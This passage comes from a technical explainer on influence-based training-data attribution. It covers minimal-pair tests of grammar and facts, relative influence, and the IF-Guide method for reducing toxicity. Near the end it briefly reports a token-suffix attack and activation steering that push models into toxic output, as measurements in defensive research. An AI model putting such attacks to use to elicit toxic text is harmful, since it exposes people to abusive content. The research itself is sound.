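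Here the correct sentence is the query and the incorrect one is the reference, the reverse of their roles in error tracing. The score is otherwise the same as the one Ladhak and colleagues used. The incorrect sentence in a minimal pair is about as good a reference as one can get, because the two sentences differ in almost nothing except the property being tested.

The grammatical test covers four properties:

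- **Existential "there" with a quantifier:** "There are few cars" is correct, "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself".
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore".

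Most of the pairs come from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs. The models use the GPT-2 architecture and are trained on text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. Those trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens have 125 million parameters, and those trained on 5.6 billion tokens have 356 million.

The factual test uses BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model chooses among 5 to 60 answers, and a fact counts as learned only if the model picks the right one in three differently worded templates. Common Corpus supports few of these facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities occur together in at least ten training sentences. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that names both entities.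 They also deleted sentences that name only one of them, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions.

The table compares the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus and on Wikipedia with their filtered counterparts.

| Property | Pairs or facts | Full model correct | Filtered model correct | Only full model correct | Only filtered model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
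| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The last column helps to judge how clean the selection is. For "there" and the negative polarity items, filtering almost never helped. For facts, the filtered model gained about six correct answers for every ten it lost. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model that has hardly read about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains may also be due to chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders. If so, a similar number of the losses are probably due to chance too, and the removed sentences don't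 explain why the full model knows those facts.

### How many removed sentences the contrast finds

Sindlinger and colleagues searched a sample of five million sentences in which each grammatical property was as common as in the full corpus. For each fact, they added all the removed sentences for that fact to a fixed sample of the remaining text. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, using compressed gradients for all three. The table shows the precision at 10 of the contrastive score for the 5.6-billion-token model.

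| Property | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. TrackStar did best on facts, but its precision was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar's low value for wh-islands may be a side effect of its curvature matrix, which damps whatever the queries have in common. Every wh-island query is a wh-question, so the matrix could be damping the construction itself. However, the same correction did not hurt TrackStar's result for "there", where the queries are just as uniform.

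BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision, but this reflects how the sentences were labeled more than where the model's knowledge came from. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so a contrastive word search looks for sentences with "himself". The filter for reflexives also matches words, so it counts every sentence with "himself" as a hit. In the negative polarity pair above, the word that differs is "not", and most sentences with "not" contain no polarity item, so BM25 did worse than the best gradient method. BM25 matched the best gradient method on wh-islands, which is harder to explain because "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" contain the same words and BM25 ignores word order.

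BM25 did substantially better on facts when it ranked by the correct sentence alone than when it used the contrast. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels everything the two sentences share, including the subject, "Paris", and leaves a search for "France" without "Germany". A sentence about French wine then scores about as high as one that places Paris in France. A gradient keeps some information about the subject, because the model predicts "France" from a context that contains "Paris".

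These precision values depend on several choices in the setup. In a manual check of 100 candidate sentences, the filter for wh-islands had a precision and a recall of only 0.62, so many sentences have the wrong label. The filter for "there" did better, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.78. The rule for choosing queries also matters. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves the other reflexives whole, so summing log-probabilities puts "himself" at a disadvantage. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reduces the number of reflexive queries from 354 to 222 and raises K-FAC's precision from 30.3% to 46.2%. For negative polarity items, the same change leaves only 8 queries, and the precision falls from 50.9% to 27.5%. The order of the three methods stays the same. All the results come from a single random seed, and influence scores are known to be sensitive to the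 seed.

Even different ways of computing K-FAC can differ in which individual sentences they rank as important, despite having similar precision. In a small comparison with 16 pairs per property, Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 between the query-batching scheme of Grosse and colleagues and two schemes based on compressed gradients, but the precision at 10 differed by at most 6 points between query batching and the best scheme.

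A more serious problem is that precision was also fairly high for pairs that don't meet the selection rule. For reflexives and wh-islands, it was only slightly higher when the full model had learned the pair from the removed sentences than when it had not. On reflexives, K-FAC was significantly more precise for models trained on less data, yet for the smallest model, at 68 million tokens, filtering raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. That model's success can hardly have depended on the sentences the method found, so at least part of the precision must come from the resemblance between the query and sentences with the same construction.

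### Ranking without the incorrect sentence

To isolate the effect of the contrast, Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC to rank the same training sentences in three ways: by the contrastive score, by influence on the correct sentence alone, and by negative influence on the incorrect sentence alone.

For reflexives and negative polarity items, the contrast gave much higher precision than either sentence alone. For "there" and wh-islands, it stayed close to the ranking by the correct sentence. It also added little for facts, and repeating that comparison with TrackStar gave the same result.

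The difference probably depends on how much of the query the property takes up. In "There are few cars", the construction under test is most of the sentence, so anything that makes this sentence more likely tends to contain it. In a BLiMP pair for reflexives, such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" with "herself" as the wrong ending, only the last word carries the property, and the other nine contribute gradients about actresses, thinking and healing. This case is closer to a factual error in a long summary, where Ladhak and colleagues also found that the contrast made the largest difference.

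The incorrect sentence was the weaker signal throughout. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to there being one right form but many wrong ones, with the reference covering just one of them. For facts, the training data usually contain no sentences that specifically support a wrong answer such as "Paris is in Germany", so subtracting the wrong answer's influence removes little that matters. This asymmetry may be weaker in error tracing, because the model actually produced the wrong output and the corrected version may have plenty of support in the data.

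Sindlinger and colleagues consider ranking by the correct sentence alone more realistic, since a user normally has no minimal pair and may not know which version is right. But the contrast is more realistic for someone investigating a known error, who has the wrong output and can often write the correction.

### What else ranks highly

Most of the top-ranked sentences from outside the removed set still had some grammatical connection to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that a masculine pronoun goes with "boy". For negative polarity items, the partial matches included sentences with a negation or a polarity item, but not both. The frequency of each type varied with the property and the amount of training data.

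In the 5.6-billion-token model, most hits reused the exact item that the query tested, such as "himself" for a query with "himself". The share was 96.3% for reflexives, 98.7% for wh-islands, 88.5% for existential "there" and 79.0% for negative polarity items. The contrast directs the search to the right word, but these figures are little evidence that it also finds sentences that teach the general rule with other words.

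For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Sentences with one entity are far more common in the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues regard them as partly legitimate evidence, since a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. Some of the other top sentences expressed the relation with a different answer, such as "Germany" and "capital of" (4–9%), or contained "capital of" with neither entity (2–13%). Such sentences support the form of the query more than its content. If the query were a factual error, deleting them would probably do little to correct it.

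Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether the mean contrastive score was positive for the removed sentences and higher than for the rest of the corpus, as expected. This held for most combinations of property, method and model size, but not for negative polarity items with gradient similarity, or for reflexives with either gradient similarity or K-FAC. K-FAC failed this test on reflexives even though 30% of its top ten results for them are hits, probably because the removed set contains sentences with "herself" as well as "himself". When "himself" is correct, the "herself" sentences support the *reference* and get negative scores, which lower the average without affecting the top of the list.

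### Normalising before subtracting

Sindlinger and colleagues scale each gradient to length one after the curvature correction, as TrackStar does. Write $\tilde g = H^{-1/2} g$ for a corrected gradient, so that the plain influence is the dot product $\tilde g_q^\top \tilde g_z$. Their contrastive score is then a difference between two cosines:

$$\left(\frac{\tilde g_q}{\lVert \tilde g_q\rVert} - \frac{\tilde g_r}{\lVert \tilde g_r\rVert}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\tilde g_z}{\lVert \tilde g_z\rVert} .$$

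Let $s$ be the direction that stands for everything the two sentences share, and write $\tilde g_q = \alpha s + a$ and $\tilde g_r = \beta s + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular to $s$. Plain subtraction leaves $(\alpha - \beta)\,s$ of the shared part, which is zero when $\alpha = \beta$. After normalisation, the remainder is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert \tilde g_q\rVert} - \frac{\beta}{\lVert \tilde g_r\rVert}\right) s .$$

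This is zero only if the shared part makes up the same proportion of both gradients. When the shared parts are equal in size, that requires the two gradients to have the same length. Normalisation therefore helps when the gradients differ only in length, as in the earlier example of a long reference text, but it can put the topic back when plain subtraction would have removed it.

Suppose the query gradient is $(10, 1, 0)$ and the reference gradient is $(10, -5, 0)$, where the components represent the topic, the property and unrelated content, in that order. Plain subtraction gives $(0, 6, 0)$, which removes the topic. The gradients have lengths 10.05 and 11.18, so normalising them before subtracting gives $(0.101, 0.547, 0)$, which keeps some of the topic. This can change how training examples rank. A sentence that shares only the topic might have gradient $(3, 0, 0)$, and a long document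 that has the property once among unrelated material might have gradient $(0, 0.4, 3)$. Their plain contrastive scores are 0 and 2.4, which correctly ranks the document first. When the training gradients are normalised too, the scores are 0.101 and 0.072, and the sentence ranks first.

The two gradients in a minimal pair are unlikely to have exactly the same length. The gradient of a word's log-probability tends to be larger when the word is less probable, and a model that has learned the rule gives "herself" a low probability after "The boy hurt". A longer reference gradient leaves a positive amount of the shared content in the score, which favours training text that is merely on topic. The two sentences share most of their words, so the difference in length is probably small, but the shared part of their gradients is large.

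One can avoid this by taking the difference between the raw gradients of the query and reference, and normalising only the training gradient. In the example, the topic-only sentence then scores 0 and the long document scores 0.79.

### Relative influence

Dividing by the size of the training gradient suppresses generic examples, with or without a reference. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced this method because plain influence functions kept returning the same few outliers and mislabelled examples for many different queries. Such examples have a high loss and large gradients, so they affect almost everything the model does.

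Barshan and colleagues therefore asked which training example has the most effect on the query for a given amount of change to the model. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to example $z$ moves the parameters by a distance of $\epsilon \lVert H^{-1} g_z \rVert$. If this distance may be at most $\delta$, the largest permitted weight is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g_z \rVert$. The largest possible effect on the query is then proportional to the ratio on the left:

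$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1} g_z \rVert} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{I(z,q)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}} .$$

The ratio on the right follows from limiting how much the model's predictions may change, measured as the expected squared change in loss on outputs sampled from the model. Its denominator contains the influence of the training example on itself, $I(z,z) = g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$, though the derivation uses the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. Both ratios turn a dot product into a kind of cosine, much as TrackStar's normalisation does.

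Barshan and colleagues found the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Plain influence chose only 2,704 different training images, while the two relative versions chose 8,582 and 8,776. The images chosen by plain influence had an average probability of 0.17 for their labels under the model, while those chosen by the relative versions averaged 0.93 and 0.94. They also deleted the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained the model each time. Deleting the images chosen by relative influence had about 80% as much effect on the test image as deleting those chosen by plain influence, but less than a tenth as much effect on the rest of the training set.

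A classifier that predicts the language of a surname gives a clearer example. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

Relative influence can be a disadvantage for tracing errors. If a mislabelled example caused the error, its high loss gives it a long gradient, so relative influence scales down the example one is looking for. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see both rankings. Normalisation can also rank the wrong texts too highly. In the factual test, 22% of K-FAC's top results on Wikipedia were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the normalisation, which gives a single mention of an entity more weight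 in a very short text.

However, relative influence can't replace the contrast, because a document that shares only the query's topic can still have a high cosine with the query, as in the earlier example with two parameters. The previous test's ranking without the incorrect sentence was also a test of relative influence. The length of the query gradient is constant for a fixed query, so ranking by the normalised influence on the correct sentence is the same as ranking by the right-hand ratio above, apart from the approximations. This ranking was nearly sufficient for "there" and wh-islands, but reflexives and negative polarity items also needed the contrast.

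### Retraining without the indirect evidence

The partial matches in the top ten may not have taught the model anything. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by deleting such sentences and retraining. They were studying how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the relevant construction.

Their query covers hundreds of minimal pairs at once. For a correct sentence $x^+$ and an incorrect one $x^-$, they define the margin and the loss as

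$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\bigl(g_{x^+} - g_{x^-}\bigr),$$

which is the contrast within the pair, apart from the sign and a weight. The weight is 0.5 when the model has no preference. It falls to 0.05 when the correct sentence is 20 times as probable as the incorrect one, and rises to 0.95 when the incorrect sentence is 20 times as probable. The query thus emphasises pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues used only pairs that it gets right. Dai and colleagues average the gradient over 307 to 462 pairs per grammatical phenomenon. They subtract the raw gradients and use relative influence only on the training side, so shared components that are equal in the two sentences cancel completely.

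The models are small, with 67 million parameters, and were trained for up to 40 epochs on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC, excluded those that a filter identified as direct examples, and took the top 60,000 of the rest as indirect evidence. They deleted these sentences and retrained from the same initial parameters with the same data order. They repeated this for five initialisations and evaluated the models on minimal pairs that had not been used in the ranking. As controls, they deleted either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 with the highest BM25 scores.

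| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Existential "there" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| Polarity items with "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives of the type "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

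For every phenomenon and every initialisation, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed, with a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on another. These results strongly support combining the contrastive query with relative influence, but the experiment had no control that ranked by the correct sentences alone, so it can't isolate the effect of the contrast.

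The largest losses should be interpreted with some caution. Choosing at random gives 50%, so an accuracy of 6.3% means that the model consistently prefers the incorrect sentence. Because the ranking selects training sentences that favour the correct choice, deleting them may reverse a weak preference without removing any knowledge of a rule. Dai and colleagues warn that for poorly learned phenomena the deletions may only shift preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. The losses tended to be largest where the original model was least accurate. On existential "there" and subject–verb agreement, which the models had learned well, accuracy fell by between 3 and 5 points.

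For five phenomena with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 of them, which lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect evidence did. On superlative quantifiers such as "at least", accuracy was 71.3% after removing direct examples and 40.1% after removing indirect evidence. But they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, and many direct examples remained in the corpus, so the comparison doesn't show that the model learns less from direct examples.

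The share of a ranking that counts as direct evidence depends heavily on the definition. For existential "there", 90% of the 100 most influential sentences were direct examples. For reflexives after a relative clause, only 1.4% were, although these test pairs come from the same BLiMP set that Sindlinger and colleagues used. Their filter accepted any sentence with a reflexive, while the filter of Dai and colleagues also required a relative clause inside the subject, which only about one training sentence in 10,000 has. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counts as direct evidence under the broad definition but as indirect evidence under the narrow one. Low precision can therefore mean that the definition is too narrow, and the retraining results suggest that some of the supposed misses do affect the model.

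The indirect evidence shared structure with the phenomenon more than vocabulary. Its BM25 similarity to the test pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences, but in the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, it met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Some of it was the same construction with different words, because a few filters match only the nouns or verbs in BLiMP. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for the agreement between "those" and a plural noun because "products" isn't one of the BLiMP nouns.

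Phenomena in the same BLiMP category also shared more indirect evidence, with an average overlap of 11.7%, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different categories. The overlap was 38% between agreement in phrases like "this sketch" and agreement in phrases with an adjective, like "this upset child". Deleting the evidence for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

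## Finding toxic training text by subtracting a harmless average

A broad trait such as toxicity has no closely matched reference like a corrected summary or the other half of a minimal pair. Toxic text includes insults, threats, slurs and sexual abuse, and no single edit makes all of it harmless. IF-Guide, a method by Coalson and colleagues, instead subtracts the mean gradient of thousands of harmless outputs from that of thousands of toxic ones. It uses the difference to find training tokens that make toxic output more likely, then trains a new model with a penalty for predicting those tokens.

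### Plain influence from toxic outputs

Coalson and colleagues first tried this without a reference. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on one billion tokens of web text from OpenWebText. As queries, they used continuations of prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark that an automatic classifier, Detoxify, marked as toxic, because the model's own toxic outputs were too rare and too similar to each other. They scored every training example by its influence on the average of these queries, removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%, and retrained the model from scratch each time.

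Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell by 13%. There was no run with a random half removed, so some of this damage may come from training on half as much text. Even so, the ranking was poor. When Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify itself to replace toxic training examples with clean ones, the same model's toxicity fell by 39% and its perplexity didn't rise.

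One reason is the familiar problem of common words. Another is that each training example is a chunk of 2,048 tokens. A single score for the whole chunk can miss one abusive sentence in a long news report, and deleting the chunk also deletes the rest of the report.

### The harmless average

IF-Guide addresses the first problem with a reference and the second with token-wise scores. Let $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ be the mean gradient of the log-probability of the toxic continuations, each given its prompt, and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ the same mean for the harmless ones. The score of token $t$ in training document $z$ is

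$$S_{z,t} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} g_{z,t},$$

where EK-FAC approximates the curvature. The published paper restores the minus sign that was missing from the preprint by Coalson and colleagues.

A continuation counts as toxic if its Detoxify score is above 0.75 and as harmless if the score is below 0.25. This gives about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 harmless queries, none of which appear in the evaluation.

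An average removes less than a matched correction does. As a rough model, let $s_j$ be the typical gradient of a continuation about topic $j$, and let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the shares of toxic and harmless continuations about that topic. Then

$$\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}} \approx d + \sum_j (a_j - b_j)\, s_j ,$$

where $d$ is the part that distinguishes toxic from harmless text on the same topic. Anything equally common in both sets cancels, which should take care of most punctuation and words like "the". A topic that is more common in toxic text does not cancel. Suppose 20% of the toxic continuations and 5% of the harmless ones are about sex. The difference then still contains $0.15\,s_j$, and a sober article about contraception gets a positive score for its topic alone. The same applies to style. If toxic continuations contain more direct speech or more forum slang, the score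 also favours training text with those features.

In the minimal pairs of Dai and colleagues, every topic appeared equally often on both sides, so $a_j - b_j$ was zero by construction. For toxicity, choosing harmless continuations with the same mix of topics as the toxic ones could bring the difference closer to zero. Coalson and colleagues accept any continuation below the threshold, and their experiments don't measure how much of the topic remains after the subtraction.

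Unmatched averages also need many queries. Details of individual continuations, such as names or places, disappear only by averaging out, and the remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Tests with smaller query sets, half toxic and half harmless, are consistent with this. With 1,000 queries, the retrained model was clearly more toxic than with the full set. With 10,000 it was nearly as good as with the full set, and 50,000 brought no further gain. By comparison, Ladhak and colleagues needed only five to twenty corrected outputs.

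### Selecting the tokens

Simply taking the tokens with the highest contrastive scores was ineffective in preliminary experiments. Coalson and colleagues therefore select them in three steps:

1. They set a threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores. In a corpus of one billion tokens, about 10 million tokens score higher.
2. They rank the documents. For each one, they count the tokens above the threshold and add up the scores of those tokens. They rescale both numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean.
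3. They go down the ranking and select every token above the threshold, along with one neighbouring token on each side. They stop at 20 million tokens, which is 2% of the corpus.

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of its two components is low. A document with a count and sum of 0.8 each gets a rank score of 0.8. A document with a few extreme tokens might have a count of 0.05 and a sum of 0.4, which gives it a rank score of only 0.09. This guards against the spurious, concentrated scores that Grosse and colleagues noticed, though some documents made up mostly of repeated tokens still score highly.

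This ranking suits toxicity, which tends to come in dense passages, but it would work poorly for tracing a factual error. In the boat story, the training summaries responsible for the error each contain one wrong word, "Scotland", so the ranking would put them near the bottom of the list.

### A penalty in place of deletion

The negative result suggested to Coalson and colleagues that deletion isn't enough, because a model can still learn from the toxic text that remains. They keep the selected tokens in the data and reverse their effect on training. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in document $z$, the training loss is

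$$-\sum_{t\notin T}\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{t\in T}\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t}).$$

The first sum is the usual loss, which rewards the model for predicting the text. The second increases the loss when the model gives a selected token a high probability. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$, which Coalson and colleagues describe in their conference slides as giving the selected tokens a weight of −1 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the model isn't trained to predict these tokens but still uses them as context for later ones. The penalty adds almost no computation to training because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

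The penalty is also potentially unstable, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and a model can keep reducing this loss by making the selected tokens ever less likely. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability, is $1-p$. This shrinks towards zero in ordinary training as the model learns the token, but grows towards one under the penalty as the token becomes less likely. At $\lambda = 1$, training on the other 98% of the corpus apparently prevents instability, but at 1.5, the next higher setting tried, training broke down and the models tended to repeat tokens endlessly. Results were also sensitive to the limit on selected tokens. Raising it from 20 to 25 million increased the perplexity of Pythia-410M from 21.9 to 26.3.

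### Toxicity and fluency

For the main evaluation, Coalson and colleagues trained four models on the same billion tokens for four epochs. They generated 25 short continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts per benchmark and scored them with Detoxify. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

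They compared IF-Guide with four alternatives. Word filtering replaces training examples that contain a banned word, and toxicity filtering replaces those with a Detoxify score above 0.25. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to reweight candidate tokens during generation. The table shows the EMT on RealToxicityPrompts, on the adversarial questions of AttaQ, and on BOLD, which tests for demographic bias.

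| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary training | Word filtering | Toxicity filtering | DPO | RAD | IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.413 | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| | Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.356 | 0.413 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| | Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.437 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.440 | 0.371 | 0.481 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
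| AttaQ | Pythia-160M | 0.458 | 0.356 | 0.298 | 0.262 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| | Pythia-410M | 0.480 | 0.371 | 0.304 | 0.321 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| | Pythia-1B | 0.486 | 0.381 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.501 | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.391 | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| BOLD | Pythia-160M | 0.276 | 0.230 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.114 |
| | Pythia-410M | 0.261 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.111 |
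| | Pythia-1B | 0.246 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.097 |

Of the methods used on their own, IF-Guide had the lowest EMT on RealToxicityPrompts, where it reduced the TP from 0.56–0.59 to 0.05–0.09. RAD was better on the other two benchmarks, which consist almost entirely of harmless prompts. It was also better on the harmless half of RealToxicityPrompts, while IF-Guide was better on the toxic half. DPO was about as good as IF-Guide on BOLD, probably because its preference data came from Wikipedia, as BOLD does. Combining IF-Guide with RAD worked best on RealToxicityPrompts, with an EMT of about 0.04 or less for every model.

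The loss of fluency was small for the two smaller models and considerable for the two larger ones.

| Model | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, IF-Guide | Last-word accuracy, ordinary training | Last-word accuracy, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 25.84 | 26.77 | 0.450 | 0.433 |
| Pythia-410M | 20.80 | 21.88 | 0.476 | 0.462 |
| Pythia-1B | 18.74 | 22.22 | 0.509 | 0.464 |
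| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.83 | 23.01 | 0.507 | 0.445 |

After IF-Guide, Pythia-1B predicted harmless text worse than an ordinary Pythia-410M. Llama-3.2-1B's toxicity fell by 78%, but its perplexity rose by 29% and its accuracy fell by 12%. Coalson and colleagues had criticized plain influence for about the same damage when they deleted half the data, which reduced toxicity by 33%. They attribute IF-Guide's losses to the small training set and expect the method to do better with more data. DPO reduced toxicity less than IF-Guide, but it raised accuracy for all four models and barely changed perplexity.

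Applying the penalty later harmed performance much less. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned six already trained models on up to 800 million more tokens. For two of them, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B, they used the publicly released weights. EMT fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7, while perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. In one example, the prompt was a gamer's complaint that everyone would try to kill them on the third turn. The original Pythia-2.8B's output suggested that the players go and kill each other, while the fine-tuned model's output suggested that they "might as well try and outplay them".

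The results for the two largest models provide little evidence about attribution. These models learned their toxicity from the Pile, but the penalised tokens came from OpenWebText and were scored using a smaller model. The tokens served as examples of what to avoid, whether or not they resembled the text that had made the models toxic.

Coalson and colleagues also argue that a model trained with IF-Guide never acquires toxic concepts. They examined which tokens each layer of Pythia-1B favoured on 426 prompts that drew a toxic reply from the ordinary model. In the ordinary model and the DPO model, toxic tokens began to gain probability around the tenth layer and ended at 0.16 and 0.13 respectively. In the IF-Guide model they never exceeded 0.004. However, a second test shows that the IF-Guide model did learn what toxic text looks like. The researchers computed the average difference between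 the model's activations on toxic and harmless prompts, then added or subtracted multiples of it during generation. Adding it had no effect on the IF-Guide model, but subtracting it made the model produce toxic text for every prompt, raising both toxicity measures to 1.0, far above the ordinary model's level. This is to be expected, because a model has to predict where certain tokens would occur in order to avoid them.

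The avoidance does make the model harder to attack. Coalson and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that, when added to a prompt, would make the model produce a specific toxic continuation. With 100 prompts, the attack worked 39 to 43% of the time on the ordinary and DPO versions of Pythia-410M, and 22% of the time on the IF-Guide version.

### Which parts of the method matter

IF-Guide differs from plain influence in several ways at once. Coalson and colleagues tested some of them on Pythia-410M with RealToxicityPrompts.

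| Version | EMT | TP | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.571 | 0.575 | 20.80 | 0.476 |
| Full IF-Guide | 0.135 | 0.085 | 21.88 | 0.462 |
| Selected tokens ignored instead of penalised | 0.301 | 0.263 | 20.78 | 0.482 |
| No neighbouring tokens | 0.44 | 0.43 | 20.8 | 0.48 |
| Plain influence with penalty, without subtraction or selection steps | 0.445 | 0.434 | 21.04 | 0.481 |
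| Toxicity filtering | 0.356 | 0.334 | 20.60 | 0.464 |
| Sequences chosen by Detoxify, with penalty | 0.272 | 0.211 | 88.43 | 0.169 |

The version that ignores the selected tokens is the best evidence that the scores find relevant text. A penalty on toxic words would presumably reduce toxicity even if the model had learned nothing from those particular words. Without the penalty, the model only stops learning from 2% of its data, and EMT still falls by 47% with no loss of fluency, compared with 38% for toxicity filtering. The penalty provides the rest of the reduction, but the last row shows that it needs precise targets. When Detoxify chose whole sequences, the penalty also applied to the harmless words in them, and the model could hardly predict text any more.

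No experiment tests the effect of the subtraction alone. The plain-influence version lacks the harmless reference, but it also lacks the document ranking and the neighbouring tokens. Its EMT of 0.445, compared with 0.135 for the full method, shows only that these parts help together. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the document ranking or of scoring tokens instead of whole documents.

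The other rows make it doubtful that the subtraction causes most of the drop in toxicity. The version without neighbouring tokens has the subtraction and the document ranking, but its toxicity is practically the same as with plain influence. It may penalise fewer tokens than the full version, since only about 10 million exceed the threshold and the neighbours make up the rest of the 20 million. But the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the result, because Coalson and colleagues reached an EMT of 0.32 in another test with a limit of 5 million tokens, neighbours included. The neighbours therefore matter a great deal, and the obvious missing experiment is plain influence with neighbouring tokens.

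It is unclear why one extra token on each side matters so much. Coalson and colleagues point out that toxicity usually spans several words. Many slurs also consist of several tokens, and the later ones may have small gradients because the first makes them easy to predict, so the scores alone would select only part of the word. Including two neighbours on each side, however, raised EMT to 0.48, higher than with none, which neither explanation would lead one to expect. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window includes too much harmless text.

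Changing the threshold has more predictable effects. Lowering it to the 95th percentile raised EMT from 0.14 to 0.22, presumably because weaker tokens took up part of the 20 million token limit. Raising it to the 99.5th percentile gave 0.21. That leaves 5 million tokens above the threshold, which can't fill the limit even with all their neighbours.

Each of these comparisons rests on a single training run, without error bars, because repeating them would have meant pretraining dozens of models. The text gives an EMT of 0.24 for one neighbour, but the same configuration has 0.135 elsewhere. The TP values agree, so 0.24 is probably a misprint for 0.14.

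### One classifier for the queries and the evaluation

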